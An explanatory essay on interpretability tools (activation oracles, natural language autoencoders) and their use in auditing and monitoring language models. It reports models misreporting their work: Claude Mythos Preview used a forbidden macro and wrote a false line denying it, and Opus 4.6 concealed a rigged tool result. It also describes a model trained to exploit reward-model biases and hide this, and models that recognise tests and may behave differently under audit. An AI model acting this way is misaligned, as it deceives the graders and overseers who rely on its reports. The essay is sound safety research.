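Someone had to suggest that Othello-GPT's directions stand for "mine" and "yours" before anyone could test it. An investigator who doesn't know what an activation stands for would rather start with a description in ordinary language and test it afterwards. Language models can now write such descriptions. Because they are easy to read, people may mistake them for a transcript of the model's thoughts, so it matters what kind of description the models writing them are trained to produce.

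### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and give it prompts such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The three question marks in a row are placeholders. At each of them, after the copy's second layer, a program adds one activation *v* from the model under study, rescaled to the length of the activation *h* that is already there:

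*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

The copy then answers in words, and training moves its answers towards the correct ones. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples. Some were questions about instructions that the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were tasks in which the copy had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

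Oracles can also answer some questions unlike these. One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models.

The answers are hard to rely on, though. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when pushed to be specific. Many apparent successes may come from "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers the text near the activation and answers from that, as any reader of the text could. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers don't indicate how certain they are. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports modest improvements, partly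 from training on questions that text inversion can't answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and the oracle being able to put it into words, so a missing answer is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Researchers usually know what text a model received, but not how the model represented it. They have to hope that an oracle trained on questions about the text will also be right about the model's representations.

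### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by checking each description against the activation itself. Their method uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. One round trip works like this:

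1. A program runs the model under study on some text and records the activation *h* at one position, typically in a layer about two thirds of the way through. It rescales *h* to length 1.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. At the place reserved for the vector, the program inserts *h* where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets.
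3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads the snippets inside another fixed prompt. A final linear step turns its activation at the last token into a guess, *ĥ*.

The loss is the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which compares this loss with the error of always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

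FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose half of all activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). Always guessing the average, (0.5, 0.5), gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first kind and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, the squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.84.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the texts as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more probable when they lead to lower reconstruction error.

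This doesn't work without preparation, because a copy of the model has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads fragments of text and lists the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude is given only the text, not the activations, so its summaries are guesses. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for departing too far from the style of the warm start helps to keep the text readable.

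When Anthropic announced the method, it said that an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This standard doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. The method is useful only if explanations that meet this standard also tend to be informative and true.

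### The case for the standard

There is good evidence that these descriptions are informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests with known answers, in which another model answered questions from the descriptions alone. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small. For example, Opus 4.6's accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. The verbaliser and reconstructor also don't seem to rely heavily on a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

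In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain information that the model does not readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to work out a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions revealed information that was missing from Qwen's answers but not hidden from every reader.

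The best-known experiment concerns a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and usually ended it with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and steered the model with it at the line break only:

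*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor connects words with directions that affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because somebody could write "mouse" into a description that never mentioned a rabbit, and the resulting direction might still push the model towards "mouse".

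The steering might simply have promoted a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment in which it couldn't. A user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. This made odd numbers more common and was more effective than steering with a random direction. They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about its situation.

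Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state influences the choice, but not that it has to be a belief. A representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to steering in the same way. Small changes to the prompt also altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the effect did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

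### Starting from false descriptions

If training for reconstruction rewards true explanations, it should correct a verbaliser's initial faults. Another group of researchers tested this by training natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with altered warm starts. They used Anthropic's code, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and changed only what Claude wrote in the warm-start summaries.

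In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbaliser learned to end every description this way. The main training removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. This makes sense because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor.

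The researchers then asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries, to make the bias harder to remove. One summary compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 training steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end of training, 2 in 1,000 did, but neither expressed affection for Carthage, and one was about Carthage College. So training can remove a bias that doesn't help tell activations apart.

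In the third version, Claude had to make statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the verbalisers' claims were true of the input text. The researchers called claims that passed this test "plausible" instead of "true", because nobody knows for certain what is true of the activation.

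| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system that started with falsehoods almost caught up with the other in reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. Someone who saw only the scores of 0.68 and 0.70 would think the two systems were about equally good. The last two rows of the normal column also count against the standard, because the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds as reconstruction improved.

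### How false text can carry the right information

The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that a few true details may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Even when it was supposed to be making things up, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a language model's activation depends heavily on the word it has just read. These systems typically write three paragraphs, and the last describes the final token. Removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. A system whose warm start used only the last paragraphs still reached an FVE of 0.67.

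The other reason is that the false claims may follow a pattern. If texts about crafts lead to false claims about crafts, the reconstructor can learn which kind of text produces each kind of false claim. People might not even be able to see the pattern. For example, models trained on number sequences written by another model can pick up that model's preference for an animal, although the numbers seem unrelated to animals.

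*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits both reasons. The source text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was revealing somebody's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reconstructor could use them to recover the fact that the text had just given an unusual surname, and perhaps roughly how it was spelled.

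Some of the missing details may never have been in the activation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes recovered specific facts from Qwen2.5-7B's activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic. If the details are absent, a verbaliser that has learned to write specific-sounding descriptions will have to invent them.

The experiment with false warm starts used one fairly small and old model and little training data, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a large model. Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. The input text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about particular entities and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than either Qwen system's, so a higher FVE doesn't mean more accurate text when we compare different models either.

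Confabulation also occurs with larger models. Lek and colleagues examined the four systems that Anthropic released for open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found that the source text did not support 76% to 93% of their claims. This measure is strict because a correct claim about what the model expected next could also count as unsupported. The descriptions were still useful, since a reader who had only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

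It is less clear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly constant during training in their Claude systems. When Lek and colleagues retrained systems for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the FVE rose.

### Reading for themes

Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes rather than literally, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 system got the subject right but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers also give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring positions. Such claims were more often true. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for checking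 individual claims.

This is sensible advice for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that they did not test it for claims about what the model was thinking. Repetition also helps guard only against random inventions, because an error that the verbaliser learned from Claude's summaries could recur at every position.

Šekrst and Geld explain why the two kinds of claim differ. In their terms, the test checks whether a description identifies a state, not whether it correctly characterises what the state does. Suppose a state is described as becoming active at apologetic words such as "sorry" and reflecting the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first half of that description may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second half is what an investigator wants to know, but it improves the score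 only if its wording moves the guess closer to the original, so a false account of the state's purpose could score just as well.

They also object that advice to confirm findings by other methods is least helpful where auditors most need it. Researchers can inspect training data to learn why a model answered in Russian, but they have no independent record of whether it has a hidden aim. The objection goes a little too far, since researchers can still change the state and see whether the model behaves as the description implies. Such experiments can refute a description, though they don't settle every question about meaning.

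### What a reconstruction score leaves out

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. To see why, suppose a verbaliser wrote "mouse" whenever it would have written "rabbit", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before reconstructing the activation. Every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a person reading the description would expect the wrong rhyme. The score depends on whether the two models use words consistently with each other, not on whether they use them as people do.

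Such private codes can develop in practice. Dingeto trained small systems on artificial stories whose facts were all known, and in every ordinary run the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A reconstructor that had not trained with the same verbaliser was mostly unaffected by this wording but still responded to true claims.

Private codes don't seem to be the main problem in the released systems, however. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by the released Qwen system and replaced each with a false alternative. This clearly worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed even a topic known to be in the activation. Replacing the content words with blanks did ruin the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the gist of a description.

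Denamganaï gave a language model descriptions of activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and asked it to rank a true account of a conversation above false accounts that differed from it in one or two claims. A score of 0% meant the description helped no more than one from a different conversation, and 100% meant perfect ranking. The language model scored 12% with descriptions of Qwen's activations and about 25% with descriptions of Gemma's. With the transcript, it scored between 92% and 100%. Replacing the descriptions with an activation oracle's answers didn't close the gap.

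The descriptions were much better for telling which of several conversations an activation came from. This is roughly what they are trained for, since a reconstructor has to find the right region of activation space but never has to reject a false description close to the true one. An auditor, though, often has to choose between close alternatives, such as "the model thinks the server is real" and "the model thinks the server is part of an exercise", which share most of their words.

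### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues found that the loss can also fail to reward informative descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description reveals only that it is horizontal. Left and right cancel out on average, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it was without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, "horizontal" now helps by ruling out up. In three models, Flow-NLA preserved most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of confabulation. It still scores descriptions by how well they help predict the activation, not by whether they are true, so false wording can still be rewarded.

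Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from many layers and earlier positions. For the last 50 training steps, they used a language model to reward claims that matched the source text and penalise false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, and most other scores held steady. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to hedge. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary system had invented links to Berkeley and Loyola. The supervised system described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, which is safer but less useful.

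Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead, training it to keep chosen information readable by a linear probe so that developers can use the probe to check what the verbaliser writes. In Pythia-160M, a small model, a probe distinguished true from false claims about this information with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But developers have to choose the information in advance, and natural language autoencoders are attractive mainly because they can suggest things nobody thought to look for.

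A less demanding safeguard, which Šekrst and Geld recommend, extends the rhyme experiment to individual claims. Researchers edit a description's claim about what a state does, then run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gave that claim no support, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

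Training longer on the same objective does not reliably help. In Bazzani and Mossing's systems, every score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Another score, for whether descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, hardly responded to longer training or to any change in method. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï ran a similar test on two other models and found that the descriptions never mentioned the hint, although a linear probe could read its influence from the activations. In those models, at least, the verbaliser left out information that the activations contained.

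## What users and auditors can do with explanations of representations

How good an explanation has to be depends on what people will do with it. A description that omits a misleading hint in a text may be good enough for someone who only wants to know what the text was about, but it could ruin an investigation into why a model answered wrongly. A prisoner who loses a parole hearing because of a computer's risk score wants to know whether the decision was fair and how to challenge it. A doctor or chess player who works with a model wants to know when to follow it, and perhaps to learn from it. An auditor wants to know what a model might do in situations nobody has tested, and can often inspect its activations.

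### Reasons for a decision

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that people who want to judge a decision often don't need to know how a network computed it. They need reasons, roughly in the form of beliefs and aims. These reasons must predict the system's behaviour much better than chance, but they don't have to match anything inside the network.

The argument builds on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. We can predict a chess computer's next move far more easily by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by tracing the flow of electrons. Zerilli applies this to a network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending from 80 facts about them. Suppose it has learned to rate people as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, if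 they have many earlier offences, or if they have behaved badly in prison. We can then predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score. If the network instead gave someone a high score for being Hispanic and having a sibling with a conviction for union picketing, that person could challenge the decision without knowing anything about the network's activations.

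Zerilli also compares networks with the people they replace. A council can explain a ban on tall buildings by saying it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities, and nobody expects an account of the councillors' brain activity. Human brains are as hard to follow step by step as neural networks, so Zerilli sees no reason to hold networks to a much stricter standard by default.

A reason can predict decisions well and still be wrong about their cause. Suppose a risk score depends on criminal history and age, which correlate with race, but race is not among its inputs. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores accurately. Zerilli accepts that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still considers it valuable, because it captures a real pattern. But a lawyer who relied on it to demand that the developer remove race from the inputs would achieve nothing, since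 race isn't one of them. The lawyer might also want to know whether the network infers race from its inputs and then uses it, and finding out would require tests like Harding's on the network's internal states.

Zerilli accepts that people need a deeper explanation in other cases, such as when a system malfunctions or when the reasons don't predict its behaviour. The argument assumes these systems have no hidden motives, because they are too simple to deceive anyone. That assumption is reasonable for a network that only produces risk scores, but not for current AI agents, some of which have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

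Other philosophers think people need even less explanation than Zerilli proposes, because it is enough for a system to be reliable. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies to several of them. Alex London, for example, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman answers that those doctors could still give a reason for prescribing it, such as its success with similar patients. A model that recommends a treatment takes over part of the doctor's job, so we can expect reasons from it too. A good track record also doesn't show whether a particular decision is one of the system's mistakes, which are more common in unusual cases. Buijsman claims only that the arguments against needing explanations fail, not that he has proved explanations necessary.

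European law also requires explanations that are closer to reasons than to a record of computations. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. If such a decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a data protection case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that providing a complex formula is not enough under EU data protection law, and suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result.

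An account of a model's representations would therefore probably not satisfy these duties by itself. The statement "A direction in layer 20 was strongly active" is no more meaningful to a rejected applicant than a formula, and it leaves out what the organisation did with the score. Such an account could still support the explanation the applicant receives. For instance, if a bank says that income was decisive, editing the model's representation of income could show whether that is true.

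### Do explanations help the people who use them?

Explanations in terms of concepts don't necessarily help ordinary users, even though people think in concepts. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues asked 240 participants to work out which attributes of invented animals a classifier relied on. Some participants saw explanations based on concepts that a program had found in the network, while others saw pictures sorted by the classifier's prediction. The participants with the sorted pictures did better. The concepts had no names, so well-labelled ones might still help. But the result shows that researchers should compare any explanation with a simple set of examples before they call it useful.

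An explanation can also increase people's trust in a system without making that trust more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. These explanations mostly pointed to parts of the text and did not mention internal states. A fluent sentence about what the model was "thinking" might well be more persuasive, and there is no obvious reason it would be less likely to lead people to accept wrong advice.

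People also seem to like explanations that mention a purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, collected explanations of what cars did in 14 traffic situations and asked other participants to rate them. They rated explanations that gave a purpose, such as "it slowed down to let the other car in", higher than counterfactual ones. The best predictor of how good and trustworthy people found an explanation was how purposeful it seemed, and this was true whether they thought a person or a computer was driving.

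This supports Zerilli's view that reasons are the natural form for explanations to users. It does not show whether the reasons are right, because participants rated the explanations rather than using them to predict what the car would do next. A company could raise its ratings by adding a purpose to every explanation, even when it has no evidence for that purpose.

### Learning from a model

Professionals can often check a model's reasons against their own knowledge. Zerilli mentions a system that found that people with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia, which might suggest that they need less care. A doctor can explain that they recover more often because hospitals treat their pneumonia more aggressively. But if nobody can explain a surprising correlation, even a detailed account of the network may not show whether to act on it.

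Professionals also have to decide what to do when they disagree with a model. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that it often helps to know which evidence the professional and the model each used. If a doctor and a model reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, the doctor can be more confident in it. Buijsman objects that knowing the evidence helps less when they reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Two people who disagree in this way can ask each other why and judge whose argument is better, but a list of the features a model used doesn't give the doctor an argument to judge.

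A more ambitious hope is that professionals can learn new concepts from a model. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the continuations it preferred from worse ones it had considered, and treated these directions as candidate concepts. They kept a candidate only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

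In the final experiment, four top grandmasters worked through chess puzzles that the researchers had chosen as examples of the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and worked through new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the second set of puzzles than in the first.

The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, not from a verbal description of a direction, so nobody had to name the concepts. This avoids misleading labels, but it works only for people who know enough to see what the examples have in common. The evidence is also limited, because there were only four participants and no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Such an experiment is also unusually easy in chess, where people can use a strong program to check immediately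 which move is better. A doctor who learned a new concept from a diagnostic model would need a clinical study to find out whether the concept was any good.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

Auditors and developers, unlike users, can look at a model's activations and then at its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to study five such conversations. In each one, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to the language of the coming answer well before the answer began, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared even before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

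The model seemed to be searching for signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such data. This is very strong evidence because the descriptions suggested a cause that the researchers could check without relying on the descriptions.

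In a second case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. Some descriptions of its activations referred to deception, and a hasty investigator might have reported a deliberate lie. These references appeared only at the answer, not before it, and the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to hide it. A separate method, which estimates how features influence an output, showed that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this influenced its response more than the tool's result did. Even if the model did not plan to hide the discrepancy, its answer concealed the tool's fault from the user.

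Claims about motives are harder to check. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although the instructions forbade it, and added a line to its script saying it had used none. Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false. The descriptions also suggested that the model meant the line to mislead whoever was grading the task, which its written output never mentioned. This explanation is plausible, but there is no faulty dataset here to confirm or refute it.

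### An auditing game

To test whether a tool helps auditors, researchers need a model whose hidden aim they already know. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and another tries to discover it. Anthropic built such a model from Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did so.

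The first auditors were teams of people. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, reports that one team found the model's hidden aim by writing the beginning of a secret note and letting the model complete it. That team could also search the training data. A team limited to ordinary conversation with the model failed to find the aim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could question the model and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish that the model had learned about the reward models' biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviors. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until the resulting verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

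Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, read descriptions of the activations and found the habit labelled as a known bias of reward models. Although researchers had not trained the autoencoder on the invented documents, they had built it from copies of the audited model, which had been trained on them. The autoencoder's weights therefore already contained knowledge of the documents.

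The tool's advantage is narrower than the percentages suggest. It helped agents connect a habit with its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. It also gave no benefit when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, because searching that data for "reward model" turned up the documents almost at once. The researchers had also chosen a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for might have to try several layers.

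A success rate of 15% also means that most audits failed, so a report that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. An auditor could run the agent repeatedly. If the runs were independent, ten of them would give a 72% to 80% chance of at least one win, compared with at most 26% for agents without the tool. But the auditor, unlike the grader in the game, would not know the answer, and would need some way to tell which of the ten reports had the right explanation.

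### Signs that a model suspects a test

Auditors also need to know whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed the audit. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this result as its motivating example. The model might have been safe, or it might have recognised the tests. To help tell which, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from recognising them.

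Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but they may also suspect it without saying so. In one run of the blackmail scenario with Kyle, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and did not mention a test in its reasoning. However, a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and produced a description of the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test. Its judgements agreed with those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. A response counted as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions was judged to refer to a test.

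Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 16% of responses on a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, though it never said it suspected this. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. Two of 50 internal coding sessions also showed these signs, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations the researchers tried, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test.

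It is tempting to read 26% as the share of problems on which the model believed it was being tested, or as how strongly it believed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading it as a level of belief, because the choice of 50 tokens and the rule that one is enough are arbitrary. If *p* is the chance that any one description mentions a test, and the descriptions are independent, then

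share of responses that count as aware = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

A share of 26% requires a *p* of only about 0.6%. With 200 tokens per response instead of 50, the same *p* would give a share of about 70%. Descriptions from the same response are not independent, but the example shows how much the share depends on the procedure.

The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail scenario, the model stated its suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions revealed it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss the relevant passage. But even descriptions of tokens right next to a statement of suspicion did not mention it, and the researchers don't yet know why.

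Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The difference between tests and ordinary use was one check. In another, they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose in one direction and fell in the other. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

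The prompt-rewriting experiment is more convincing than the steering experiment. Steering adds the idea of a test to the activations themselves, so a tool that only detected this idea would pass even if the model did not believe it was being tested. The rewritten prompts changed only what the model read. But they also removed the look of an exam question, and a model could recognise that look without suspecting that its behaviour is being tested, just as a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook without thinking that anyone is watching. Some descriptions for SWE-bench showed only this kind of recognition, noting that a task fitted the benchmark's format. The difference between recognition and suspicion may not matter much for a coding benchmark, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model is hiding its real behaviour needs to distinguish them.

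Showing the model its response and asking whether it came from a test would take fewer resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue against relying on this because the model might notice clues when rereading that it missed the first time, and a deceptive model might lie. They suggest that the autoencoder is less exposed to both problems, because it receives a single activation and training rewards it for describing that activation fully. They present this as speculation, and although it is a reasonable hope, training for reconstruction does not guarantee true descriptions. They also accept that linear probes might work as well.

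For now, the figures are most useful for comparisons. If one version of a safety test gives 16% and a more realistic version gives 4% under the same procedure, the second is probably the better test. An auditor can't infer from either figure how the model would behave with no suspicion at all. To estimate that, the auditor has to reduce the suspicion, by steering or better prompts, and see whether the behaviour changes.

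### From audits to monitoring

An audit covers a limited number of conversations, but monitoring has to continue while people use the system. Anthropic considered natural language autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring during training when it introduced them in May 2026. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation, so using them to read even one transcript in full becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe takes very little compute to run.

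In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may become less informative as they grow more capable. In the same statement, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how networks work, towards research that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier.

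A monitor can be useful even if nobody should rely on it alone. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 harmless conversations. People or other software can examine 10,000 conversations much more easily than a million, so the monitor greatly narrows the search. But a company that automatically shut down every flagged conversation would be wrong more than 99% of the time, and would still miss 10 serious cases.

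Doing this calculation for a real monitor requires knowing its error rates, which are hard to measure when the misbehaviour is rare and the model's beliefs are unobservable. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. This applies both to methods that read a model's written reasoning and to methods that read its activations.

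Lindsey also wants investigators to be able to explain the causes of misbehaviour clearly to the public. Like the prisoner with the risk score, most people will be unable to inspect the model and will have to rely on someone else's account of it. If investigators tell them that a model "thought it was in a test", they should also say which tool they used to infer this, how often that tool is wrong, and whether changing the corresponding internal state changed what the model did.
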